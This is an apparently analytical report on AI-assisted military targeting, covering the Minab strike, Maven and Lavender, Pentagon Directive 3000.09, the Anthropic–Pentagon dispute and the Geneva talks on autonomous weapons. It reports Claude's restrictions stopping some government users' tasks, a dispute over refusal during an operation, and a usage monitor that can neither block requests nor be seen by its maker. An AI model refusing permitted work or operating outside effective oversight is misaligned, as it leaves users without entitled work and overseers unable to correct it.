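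American officials have disclosed little about the attack. The head of Central Command told Congress in May that it "correlated" with an American strike, and President Trump said in June that "mistakes are made". Associated Press (2026) reported that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been hit. By 23 October the Pentagon had not published its investigation. According to Lotz (2026), in *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*, the UN mission found that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible" to verify the target. The mission also found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. American officials did not answer the mission's requests for information.

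The accounts differ on which crime the mission named. Lotz reports an indiscriminate attack, whereas EconoTimes quotes a phrase about making a civilian object the target. In either case, the finding about verification would be the same if staff had drawn up the list by hand. Convicting an individual would be harder, since an officer who believed the database was correct would have made a mistake of fact. In the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), the lawyer Marta Bo treats the use of old data as a preventable failure in how people set up the system. On that view, an inquiry should examine the people who maintained and connected the databases as well as the officer who approved the strike.

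### Did software or permissive rules cause the harm?

Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, recalls two American strikes in Afghanistan that nobody blamed on AI. A 2015 strike hit a medical facility and killed at least 42 people, and a 2021 strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Officials called both tragic. If an organisation makes the same kind of mistake with and without the software, removing the software will not prevent it. The American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 is a closer parallel to Minab, because it also resulted from outdated maps and databases.

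*Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* (Goodfriend, 2024) makes a similar case about Gaza and points to the responsibility of Israeli commanders and technology companies. A calculation shows how much the rules could matter there. If an army carries out 100 strikes on people from a list in which 10% of the names are wrong, about 10 strikes would target the wrong person. If each strike also kills 15 bystanders, the worst case that the reported rules allowed, 1,500 bystanders would die.

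| Invented case | Wrongly marked people killed | Bystanders killed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported error rate and limit | 10 | 1,500 | 1,510 |
| Perfect software, same limit | 0 | 1,350 | 1,350 |
| Same software, limit of three bystanders | 10 | 300 | 310 |

Perfect software would prevent ten strikes and about a tenth of the deaths, while a stricter limit would prevent about four-fifths of the deaths with the same software. Real strikes often kill fewer people than the limit allows, but the comparison still strongly supports those who blame the rules.

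However, it leaves out the number of strikes. Abraham's sources said the army had previously reserved this kind of attack on a family home for senior commanders. Permission to kill 15 bystanders for each junior fighter has little effect if staff can find only fifty fighters a year, but it can empty whole neighbourhoods if they have 37,000 names. The total harm is the number of strikes multiplied by the harm of each. In Gaza, the software reportedly increased the number of strikes while commanders increased the harm each one did.

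*AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Opinio Juris, 2026) argues that AI could have mattered at Minab even if it did not create the faulty intelligence, because it can amplify existing failures and change the conditions in which people exercise judgement. An old database entry that does little damage while a small staff works through the records slowly becomes dangerous when a program can move it to the top of a list and the staff have minutes to check it.

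Supporters of the software reply that it could also catch such errors. After Minab, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the system, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in civilian use. A program that compared the 2018 image with the database might well have detected the football pitch. The strongest practical argument for keeping the software is that a computer can compare thousands of old entries with new images more often than any realistic number of analysts could.

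But the new checks could make staff even more confident that a recommended target is sound. Maven also cannot correct the official databases by itself, so an analyst still has to act on the warning.

The evidence so far that software has made targeting more accurate is weak. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, reports 2024 figures showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. The system has probably improved since, and those figures don't measure the accuracy of people and software working together. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, studied American strikes in Somalia, where Maven was introduced in December 2017, and found no evidence that it had reduced civilian harm. Reported harm rose, but the United States had also loosened its rules for strikes there earlier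 that year, so the rise can't be attributed to Maven alone.

Shabibi also describes a case in which the software apparently worked. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and maimed a third. The survivor said that they were farm labourers on their way home, but the American military rejected the claim of civilian harm. If he was right, people misidentified a vehicle that the software had correctly detected. Better detection would then have made the mistake more likely, because the commander would not have called in the attack if the vehicle had gone unnoticed.

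Deaths can also rise even as accuracy improves. If software halves the rate of mistaken strikes but lets a staff attack five times as many targets, the staff makes two and a half times as many mistaken strikes. Semafor raised the same worry, that automation could produce deadly errors at scale even if it is more precise than people.

### Why rules on autonomous weapons would miss these systems

Lavender, the Gospel and Maven are decision-support systems, not autonomous weapons. In the reported cases, a person approved the target and the military struck it with a conventional weapon. At Minab, people chose where the Tomahawks flew. A treaty banning all autonomous weapons would therefore not have applied to that strike or to any bombing from Lavender's list.

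Such a treaty could even encourage empty approvals, because an officer who spends 20 seconds on a name is enough to keep the whole system outside the definition. Amoroso and Tamburrini's levels of control would not help much either, because their default lets software suggest targets, though their training requirement is more relevant to the problem. However, the reported 20-second check would not meet Article 36's original demand for adequate information about each attack, whatever kind of weapon was used.

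The duty to take feasible precautions covers every attack, including those that use these systems, and the UN mission applied it to Minab without needing a rule on AI. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) reached a similar conclusion in March, based on the use of outdated intelligence. It also calls on armed forces not to base targeting decisions solely on automated or AI-generated recommendations. But "solely" leaves the same loophole, because a person who only glances at a name still adds a human element.

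More specific rules could close this gap, whether or not the final weapon is autonomous. A state could require every target record to expire unless an analyst confirms it against recent images, which would have delayed the strike on Minab. It could also require a log of what evidence the approving officer saw and for how long, and limit how many targets one officer may approve in an hour. People outside the targeting staff could measure the error rate.

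Some governments already describe the problem in these wider terms. A Chinese defence ministry spokesperson, Jiang Bin, objected to "allowing AI to excessively affect war decisions", according to TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits*. Jiang was attacking American policy, and the word "excessively" sets no limit that China would have to observe. But the objection applies to lists of recommended targets as well as to drones.

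A rule on decision support would be hard to draft because digital maps, translation programs and no-strike lists also support decisions, and heavily restricting them could put civilians at greater risk. A rule covering only software that nominates a particular person or object for attack would be more practical. Even that rule would be difficult to verify, because an inspector cannot tell from examining a bomb how long an officer looked at a screen. Outsiders can get that information only if the armed forces record it and hand it over.

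## The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons and its dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons don't cover target lists like Maven's either. Directive 3000.09, which the department issued in 2012 and rewrote in 2023, applies only to weapon systems and excludes mines and cyber operations. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic says the directive binds only the Defense Department and not the CIA, which has also used armed drones abroad.

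The current text of the directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon much as the ICRC does and explains how officials may approve one. Its central rule is that engineers must design these weapons so that the people in charge of them keep "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Contrary to what many people believe, the directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person in the loop.

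This rule covers the design of weapons and does not specify when anyone must exercise the judgement. A commander might do so by choosing a search area and launching the weapon, without ever seeing the target. The directive also does not define "appropriate". Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the rewrite had missed a chance to clear up ambiguities in the 2012 version. An official quoted in ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapon System Directive* (2023) called the rewrite "a clarification, not a major change".

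### Which weapons need senior approval

The directive separates autonomous weapons from semi-autonomous ones, which attack only what an operator has selected. The operator may select a group, such as one particular formation of tanks, but not every tank of a given model.

Most autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second.

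| Weapon | Senior approval? |
|---|---|
| Drone that follows a vehicle its pilot marked | No, semi-autonomous |
| Supervised gun that defends a crewed ship against missiles | No, exempt |
| Supervised gun that defends an uncrewed vessel against drones | No, exempt since 2023 |
| Autonomous jammer that only disrupts enemy radars | No, exempt |
| Drone that searches an area for enemy radars and attacks them | Yes |
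| Drone that searches an area for enemy soldiers and attacks them | Yes |

As the last row shows, the directive allows the Pentagon to build and use a machine that seeks out and attacks people if the three officials agree, so it is far from a ban.

Before development, reviewers must verify that the design allows appropriate human judgement and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. The weapon must also finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, or stop or request operator input. Before it enters service, reviewers examine test results, training, the operator's display and a full legal review. Engineers must also have shown that they can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways.

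The tests have to provide "sufficient confidence", but the directive gives no number. If a weapon makes no mistake in a series of independent trials, a tester can be 95% confident only that its true error rate is below about three divided by the number of trials. To show that a drone attacks the wrong object less than once in 2,000 engagements, the tester would need about 6,000 faultless trials. Few programmes could afford that many live trials, so much of the confidence has to come from simulation. The directive also states that minimising failures does not mean "never engaging targets".

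In an emergency, the deputy secretary can waive the senior review. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) excluded the legal review from this waiver. The 2023 version dropped that exclusion, but a separate paragraph, which the waiver does not cover, still requires the armed services to have lawyers review every such weapon. The 2023 version also dropped a requirement that semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms be designed not to pick new targets after losing contact with their operators. This probably makes little practical difference, because a drone designed to pick new targets in that situation counts as autonomous and needs senior approval.

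### Appropriate judgement and meaningful human control

Article 36's standard of meaningful human control is stricter than the directive about individual attacks, because it requires a person to start each one on the basis of adequate information. Under the directive, a commander could make one general judgement that covers dozens of strikes, as long as the weapon stays within the intended time and area.

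The directive is stricter than Article 36 about the weapon itself. Article 36 calls for predictable and reliable technology. The directive names the officials who must check this and requires tests against an enemy trying to fool the sensors, while Article 36 does neither. The directive also requires protection against hacking, and a new senior review if the software, the targets or the enemy's likely countermeasures change substantially.

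In Article 36's example, an uninformed person with a "fire button" has no meaningful control. Under the directive, however, the weapon could well count as semi-autonomous, because an operator formally decides on each target, and it would then not need the senior review. The rules on testing and displays would still apply, and a conscientious official might object that such an operator does not select the targets. But programme managers who want to avoid the review have a reason to add a button so that an operator formally makes the decision.

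### An overdue revision and a new command

President Trump ordered another rewrite of the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update it and requires yearly reviews after that. The Pentagon had published nothing by late September, and no new version seems to have appeared by early December, so the 2023 text is still the latest public version. The memorandum also called for a classified annex, so some of the new policy may stay secret.

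The contents of the update are hard to predict. The memorandum attributes "undue bureaucracy" to earlier administrations, which suggests fewer reviews, but it also calls for systems that are reliable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. This describes a person on the loop, and the memorandum omits the phrase about appropriate human judgement. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) thought the order could signal a major policy change. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued for a narrower update, on the grounds that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

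Meanwhile, the Pentagon is creating the Autonomous Warfare Command to buy and field such systems faster. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced it on 30 September. Oliverio (2026), in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*, linked the command to frustration with slow procurement. Myers and Tucker (2026), in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that each armed service will add its own component.

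Vincent (2026) obtained a one-page plan dated 30 November and described it in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The planners want to send the president a nominee for commander by 7 January and have the command operating by 1 October 2027. Congress must authorise a new combatant command, but the memo's two signatories wrote that without legislation the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". The mission statement, as Vincent quotes it, is about large numbers of cheap uncrewed systems and "winning the cost exchange", and does not mention human judgement.

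The new command is supposed to have "service-like authorities", but it is still unclear how it will fit into the weapons reviews. Special Operations Command already has such authorities, and the directive requires it to submit its autonomous weapons for senior approval. The new command will want weapons quickly, but if the Pentagon applies the same rule to it, it won't be able to approve them alone.

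### The two uses Anthropic refused

The dispute with Anthropic began over what a company may forbid once the Pentagon has bought its software. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes what followed, mostly from undisputed facts.

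Anthropic's terms allowed military users to analyze foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to drop all remaining limits and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, which barred the use of Claude in lethal autonomous warfare and in the mass surveillance of Americans.

Anthropic's main reason was reliability. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, told the Pentagon by email that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, given the consequences of a mistake. Anthropic also argued that AI makes possible surveillance that "existing law was not written to address", and that giving up the two limits would contradict the values its founders had built the company on. A better model might remove the objection about reliability, but not the objection of principle.

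The lawful-use clause would have mattered because lawful use includes autonomous weapons. Under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon could let a language model select targets if the weapon passed its tests and the three officials approved.

The refusal was also narrower than many people assumed, because it still allowed Claude to suggest targets to an officer. The reported use of Claude in the Iran campaign therefore breached neither limit as long as a person approved each strike. A treaty that bans only autonomous weapons would also leave this use unrestricted.

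### What the Pentagon wanted and what it did

The Pentagon held that the armed forces follow the law and that no supplier should add further rules. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI services contract. On 24 February he met Amodei. According to Anthropic's undisputed account, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them and "would never hold any veto power". He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise the Pentagon would declare the company a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

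Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, writing that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and had offered to help it move to another supplier.

At 3.47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, the president ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. His post, quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even non-military business. Formal letters dated 3 March declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) notes that no American company had received that label before.

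The Pentagon's best argument is also about reliability: a commander who can't be sure a tool will keep working has good reason not to depend on it. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a set of principles and to refuse some requests. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit appeals court accepted that such restrictions had stopped government users' tasks more than once. It added that a dispute had arisen over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in a military operation already under way.

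Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. Both accounts could be true, because people can argue over what a clause covers without objecting to the operation.

### OpenAI's agreement

Within a day of the president's order, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply its models for the Pentagon's classified networks. OpenAI said the Pentagon may use them for all lawful purposes, but not to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. It also said it would provide the models only through the cloud, keep its own safety software running and involve employees with security clearances.

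The clause on weapons is weaker than it sounds, because Directive 3000.09 does not require human control of each attack. If the three officials approved a drone that chose its own targets, the Pentagon could argue that the clause did not apply because no policy required human control. The cloud condition is probably the stronger protection, since a small drone that has lost its radio link can't consult a model in a distant data centre, although a connected weapon could.

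Disagreement within the industry continued after the agreement. OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, were among those who filed briefs in Washington supporting Anthropic.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had used two laws. Anthropic (2026) explained in its brief that each law gave the Pentagon a separate power to designate a supplier.

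| | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| What the court reviewed | A designation under a defence procurement law, and the orders of 27 February | A designation under a 2018 supply chain law |
| Early ruling | 26 March, measures blocked | 8 April, no pause |
| Main ruling | 27 August, largely for Anthropic | 25 September, for the Pentagon by two to one |
| Next step | Government expected to appeal | Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October |

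The two courts disagreed about why the government had acted. In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it. She pointed out that the Pentagon had threatened to treat the company as essential to national security days before declaring it a danger, and had kept negotiating with it afterwards. In Washington, the majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not for the company's opinions.

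The Washington majority and Lin also disagreed about the technology. The majority stressed that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude. Lin found that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. She also found that the refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which the government had cited repeatedly, involved the ordinary commercial version of Claude, not the one the Pentagon used. If Lin is right, the fear that a model might refuse in the middle of an operation applies just as much to any model that replaces Claude.

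The legal question in Washington was whether limits that a supplier declares openly can be a "supply chain risk". The statute describes people who may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority thought this wording broad enough to cover such limits, and Judge Karen Henderson dissented. In *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the technology industry's trade association CCIA called the result troubling because contractors can no longer tell what may count as a risk. CCIA's members sell to the government, so they have their own interest in a narrow reading of the statute.

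Nobody in either case denied that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers, and the dispute was over the penalty for Anthropic's refusal. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported Anthropic's argument that the government could simply not buy the model, and Lin agreed.

The Washington ruling keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems and of contractors' work for the Pentagon. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Krumins and Ligon, 2026) listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to hear the case because that court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

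### What a contract can enforce on a classified network

If an officer connected Claude to a drone and let it choose targets, which the contract forbids, Anthropic would not find out from the software. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic's limits on military use were purely contractual. The company could not enforce them technically and had no direct view of how the Pentagon used the model. The government version of Claude contains a monitor that gives each request a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot block anything.

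The company would depend on a leak, a news report or a question from a contractor to find out. It could then sue, decline to renew the contract or stop supplying new versions. All of these responses would come after the strike, and a lawsuit over secret operations would be slow.

Training can limit how a model is used on a closed network in a way that a contract can't, because the model keeps its tendency to refuse. But a model that ranks vehicles by their resemblance to a rocket launcher cannot detect whether the ranking goes to an analyst or straight to a weapon. If its makers trained it to refuse whenever this was unclear, it would also refuse a good deal of legitimate work.

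The clause still has some value, because military lawyers read contracts, most officers would not knowingly break one, and a written limit gives somebody inside the department a reason to object. But there is no inspector who has a security clearance and access to the logs and does not work for the commander using the system. A supplier can't provide such an inspector, though it can ask for one in a contract.

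The June memorandum, by contrast, requires that no company be able to disable or degrade an AI system on which American forces depend, and it orders agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against this policy. Read literally, the policy should not affect a purely contractual limit, because such a limit does not disable anything. Crowell & Moring read it more broadly, as a threat to any supplier that wants to restrict how the government uses its products.

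### Who should decide how much control is enough?

The argument for letting the supplier set limits is that it knows the product best. Amodei told the Pentagon that the proposed limits came from how "these particular models behave", including the ways they fail. A supplier that thinks its product is unsafe should not sell it as safe, and a customer in a hurry may not want to hear about the problem. But a company's directors answer to shareholders, not to voters or the people under attack. One company's refusal also doesn't bind others, and the Pentagon found another supplier within a day.

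Commanders, on the other hand, know the operation, answer for its results and may lose their own people if a system stops working. Todd Blanche, then acting attorney general, argued after the April ruling that operational control belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company" (CGTN, 2026). This is persuasive for decisions within a mission, but much less so for the standard itself, because the Pentagon writes Directive 3000.09, interprets "appropriate", grants the waivers and can rewrite the text whenever it likes. The staff cuts reported before the Minab strike are a reason not to leave the standard to the Pentagon alone.

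A legislature can bind every supplier and agency, and its rules outlast a defence secretary. The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed such rules in June in its draft defence bill. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the bill would turn the directive's review process into law. Operators would have to be able to supervise and stop a weapon, and the weapon would have to keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The bill would also set up a register of failures and near misses, and forbid AI from deciding whether to launch a nuclear weapon.

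The committee largely endorsed autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Its draft repeats the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", though it adds some content. The draft would also rely on the Pentagon's testing office, whose budget the administration had proposed to cut by two-thirds.

Congress still has the best claim to set the minimum, because it is the only one of the three that can both require the armed forces to keep records and give outsiders the right to read them. Anthropic's contract lacked those records. The supplier could still say what its product can't do and decline a sale, and commanders would decide everything above the minimum.

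None of this would bind China or Russia, which is the strongest argument for international law. A commander who expects to face faster machines may see a minimum level of human control as a handicap if it applies only to American forces, but not if it applies to opposing forces too. International humanitarian law already binds all sides, but states have not agreed on how much human control it requires, and the United States has preferred non-binding commitments in the Geneva talks.

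## The United Nations talks in Geneva, 2013 to 2026

States have argued over human control mainly in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which contains the ban on blinding lasers. Its 128 member states include the United States, Russia, China and India. They decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Much of the argument has been over which verb should describe their task.

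In November 2013 the member states agreed only to "discuss" autonomous weapons. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* traces the talks from the early informal meetings of experts to the decision in 2016 to set up the Group of Governmental Experts. In 2019 the member states adopted eleven guiding principles, including one on accountability, under which people remain responsible for decisions to use a weapon. This principle gives a court some idea of whom to try, but it doesn't specify what a commander must know before an attack.

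Two years later the ICRC and several campaign groups pushed for treaty negotiations, but in December 2021 states agreed only to keep talking, as Al Arabiya's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate 'killer robots'* (2021) reported. Amnesty International UK counted 68 countries that wanted a legal instrument, and wrote that campaigners were considering a separate process like the ones that produced the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions.

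In 2023 the member states gave the expert group a stronger mandate, to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". An instrument can be a binding treaty or a political declaration, so opponents of a treaty could help write the elements without conceding anything. The group met for 30 days over three years under a Dutch ambassador, Robert in den Bosch, who revised a draft called the "rolling text" as the talks went on.

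### What the December 2025 draft required of a commander

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* of 18 December 2025 describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention. Delegates had accepted the wording only provisionally.

Suppose a commander wants to send a loitering munition to hunt for rocket launchers behind the front. The draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and listed five measures to ensure it:

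1. A person in a responsible chain of command assesses the legal obligations, with "due regard for ethical considerations".
2. Those responsible can anticipate and control the weapon's effects, partly by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks.
3. The weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters, for example by learning in flight.
4. Somebody can switch the weapon off in time, or it destroys or disables itself.
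5. The commander keeps the weapon within a defined perimeter and uses it only against military objects.

The second measure comes closest to meeting Article 36's concern about large and long searches. But the draft contained no figures, so a commander could comply by setting limits of 400 square kilometres and ten hours. The fourth measure would allow a weapon that nobody can recall, as long as it eventually disables itself. The draft also used only "should" for these measures, so states would not be required to take them.

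### From "meaningful" to "context-appropriate"

The Geneva wording looks like a compromise between the campaigners' vocabulary and the Pentagon's. "Control" is in the campaigners' phrase "meaningful human control", while "appropriate" and "judgement" are in Directive 3000.09. "Context-appropriate" also allows the required level of control to differ between a naval gun and a drone over a town, which Amoroso and Tamburrini had recommended. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists a background paper in which the chair linked the new phrase to the weapons' critical functions. According to ThePrint, the phrase was meant to ensure that weapons which pick and attack targets by themselves comply with humanitarian law.

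The compromise failed in March 2026, when the American delegation refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead (Varella, 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*). Good faith and care concern the commander's state of mind, whereas control concerns whether the commander can affect the result. A careful officer who sincerely believes that a valley is empty could launch a weapon that nobody can predict or stop and would still satisfy the American wording.

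Opponents of such terms argued that existing humanitarian law does not contain them. The treaties do not, but Pakistan replied that the useful question was whether the safeguards could deal with this century's problems. Varella, who writes for a group that campaigns for a ban, also quotes Belgium's warning against a "consensus spree" in which delegates reach agreement by deleting paragraphs.

### What delegates cut, and when

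UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a draft final report of 7 July 2026, a revised draft of 3 September and the final report. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) summarises the main paragraphs of the July draft. Delegations described the final report at a preparatory meeting a week after they adopted it. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* is an automatic transcript of that meeting.

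| Subject | December 2025 | July 2026 | Final report, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit | Use prohibited | Use prohibited | Weaker or missing, according to Brazil |
| Predictability and reliability | Neither word, but users must be able to anticipate effects | Both required, with traceability and explainability | Removed |
| Ethical considerations | "Due regard" | Apparently kept | Removed |
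| Practical measures for human control | Five | Four | Less guidance, according to Panama |
| Use only against military objects | Yes | Removed | Absent |
| Ban on weapons that target people | No | No | No |

Some of these losses came well before September. The restriction to military objects, the fifth measure in the December draft, had been dropped by July. None of the three versions banned weapons that target people.

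Brazil, Cuba and Mexico all complained that the rolling text had dropped predictability, reliability or both. Brazil overstated this by saying that every earlier version had included them, since the December version contains neither word. The July draft required both, and the ICRC considered that paragraph essential because it gave practical effect to the ban on indiscriminate weapons. Without it, a state could accept the final text and still field a drone whose own engineers cannot predict how it will behave in a new city.

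Panama and Cuba also confirmed that the reference to ethical considerations was gone. The reference would have been hard to enforce because nobody had defined "due regard". But it was the only one of the five measures that explicitly called for a commander to consider more than whether an attack was legal.

The third reported deletion is harder to verify. NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Washington Post report, describes the removal of a requirement that humans verify AI-identified targets before a strike. The December draft has no such requirement. Its nearest equivalent is the human assessment of legal obligations, which covers the effects of the weapon's identification, selection and attack functions. A strict duty to verify each target would also have been out of place in the draft, because a weapon that needs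 a person to confirm every target falls outside its definition of an autonomous weapon. The Post may have overstated the clause on legal assessment, or delegates may have added and then removed a separate clause in 2026.

Two further cuts received less attention. On the night of 4 September, delegates probably dropped or weakened limits on a weapon's ability to change its mission parameters. Türkiye had still referred to a paragraph on those parameters that afternoon, but a week later France listed the limits among the missing elements. France also regretted the absence of the legal review of modified weapons, which the December draft had included. The United States said the group had needed more time on that issue. Yet the Pentagon's own directive requires a new senior review after a substantial change to a weapon's software, so the United States probably objected to an international text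 that prescribes such reviews, not to the reviews themselves.

### Who made the cuts

According to NV, the Post relied on documents and three people familiar with the talks. They said that American and Russian diplomats worked through the text for about 15 hours in private, with the cameras off. Each side brought about ten lawyers, nearly twice the size of other delegations, and the changes came too fast for small delegations to follow. Neither government answered the newspaper's questions.

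The public record supports part of this account. The cuts are well established, but the evidence on who demanded them comes mostly from anonymous sources. Austria complained that "a few delegations" had brought fundamental changes at the last minute, but did not name them. The chair had "stopped the clock" on Friday afternoon, a diplomatic device that lets a meeting continue past its deadline while officially ending on time. The report is therefore dated 4 September, although Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the talks ended early on 5 September.

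A change in word order may matter more than the deletions. The ICRC described the July draft as requiring "human judgement and control", but the United States, Brazil and Singapore described the final report with the phrase "control and human judgement". In the second phrase, "human" applies only to judgement, so a government lawyer could argue that software may supply the control. Italy added that people may exercise judgement and control "directly or indirectly", which could cover a commander who set the limits hours earlier. France still understood the report to confirm that humans control these weapons.

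### A definition with a gap in it

The group did agree on a description of a lethal autonomous weapon system, which it had failed to do for years. Shortly before the report was due for adoption, In den Bosch read out his understanding of the paragraph containing it, according to a United Nations transcript. He said the description depends on what a weapon "is capable of", not on what its designers intended or what it mainly does. On this reading, a Kargu-2 counts as an autonomous weapon even while a pilot is flying it, if it can select and attack targets by itself. This partly avoids the problem that autonomy may be only a setting, because nobody has to prove which setting the operator used.

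The description excludes weapons that attack a "specific group of targets". In den Bosch explained that the people planning or carrying out the attack must have chosen that group themselves, for example a particular formation. If they specify only a category and the weapon determines which objects fit it, the weapon still counts as autonomous. The description would therefore cover a weapon sent to destroy any launcher in a valley, but not one sent to destroy the six launchers at a certain crossroads.

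Directive 3000.09 draws almost the same line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons, which may help explain why the American delegation praised the description as flexible and clear. The description's weak point is the word "group". If the six launchers scatter while the munition is in the air, it has to identify which vehicles the commander meant, and a state could still call them one group. The chair's reading would help prevent abuse, and Colombia asked that future work build on it as well as on the report. But it is an oral statement by a chairman whose term is over. "Consensus Without Agreement?", the subtitle of *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) on the legal blog EJIL: Talk!, is a fair question.

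### Is existing law enough?

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the campaign for a binding protocol. They believe the laws of war were not written with automated targeting in mind. Austria fears that, without common rules, each country will interpret the law in its own way and so weaken it. New Zealand wants shared standards that last. Both told the September meeting that more discussion would not resolve the remaining differences. Panama suggested cutting the annual meetings to five days if the group was only going to repeat itself.

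Russia holds that humanitarian law already fully covers autonomous weapons, and sees no convincing case for further restrictions. It says these weapons can even reduce harm. It accepts that human control is important, wording the American delegation would not use, but wants each state to choose the form of that control. This concession is of almost no use to other states, because a government could call almost any procedure human control.

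The United States opposes new text less firmly. It prefers voluntary norms, but in September it asked for more meetings, legal and technical subgroups, and a detailed account of how existing rules apply. It also proposed that states voluntarily exchange information on their practice. Such exchanges could be useful because outsiders know very little about how armed forces test and supervise these weapons, but states could still withhold practices they were ashamed of.

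India's main concern is access to technology. It opposes rules that stigmatise new technology or impede legitimate research, and it argues that states live in "different security realities". A country with hostile neighbours may feel unable to give up a weapon that a safer country would not need. India therefore wanted the group to keep deliberating and opposed any parallel set of rules elsewhere.

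Türkiye, where STM makes the Kargu-2, joined the September consensus, but on strict conditions. It stated that the elements create no new obligations and that the references to control do not require "constant direct human control" in every phase. It also opposed using the group's work as a step towards a binding treaty, and did not want to have to share source code or training data. A treaty could fairly easily meet the condition on constant direct control, because few treaty supporters want a person to steer a missile-defence gun and the December draft did not require it.

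China said little in September. It supported further work on rules within the CCW and a new mandate that every state could accept. This position lets China stay on good terms with both camps without committing to anything until the others agree.

Some governments sought a compromise. Switzerland favoured a binding treaty but was open to combining binding and non-binding parts. France preferred negotiations but offered to accept a weaker mandate that could win consensus. Singapore warned that a treaty would hardly work if the states with the most capable weapons stayed out, and thought a premature one would not be the "gold standard" its supporters hoped for. Britain repeatedly called the CCW its preferred forum, but Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* noted that Britain had not joined the 42 states, 14 of them NATO members, that declared the draft ready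 for negotiation.
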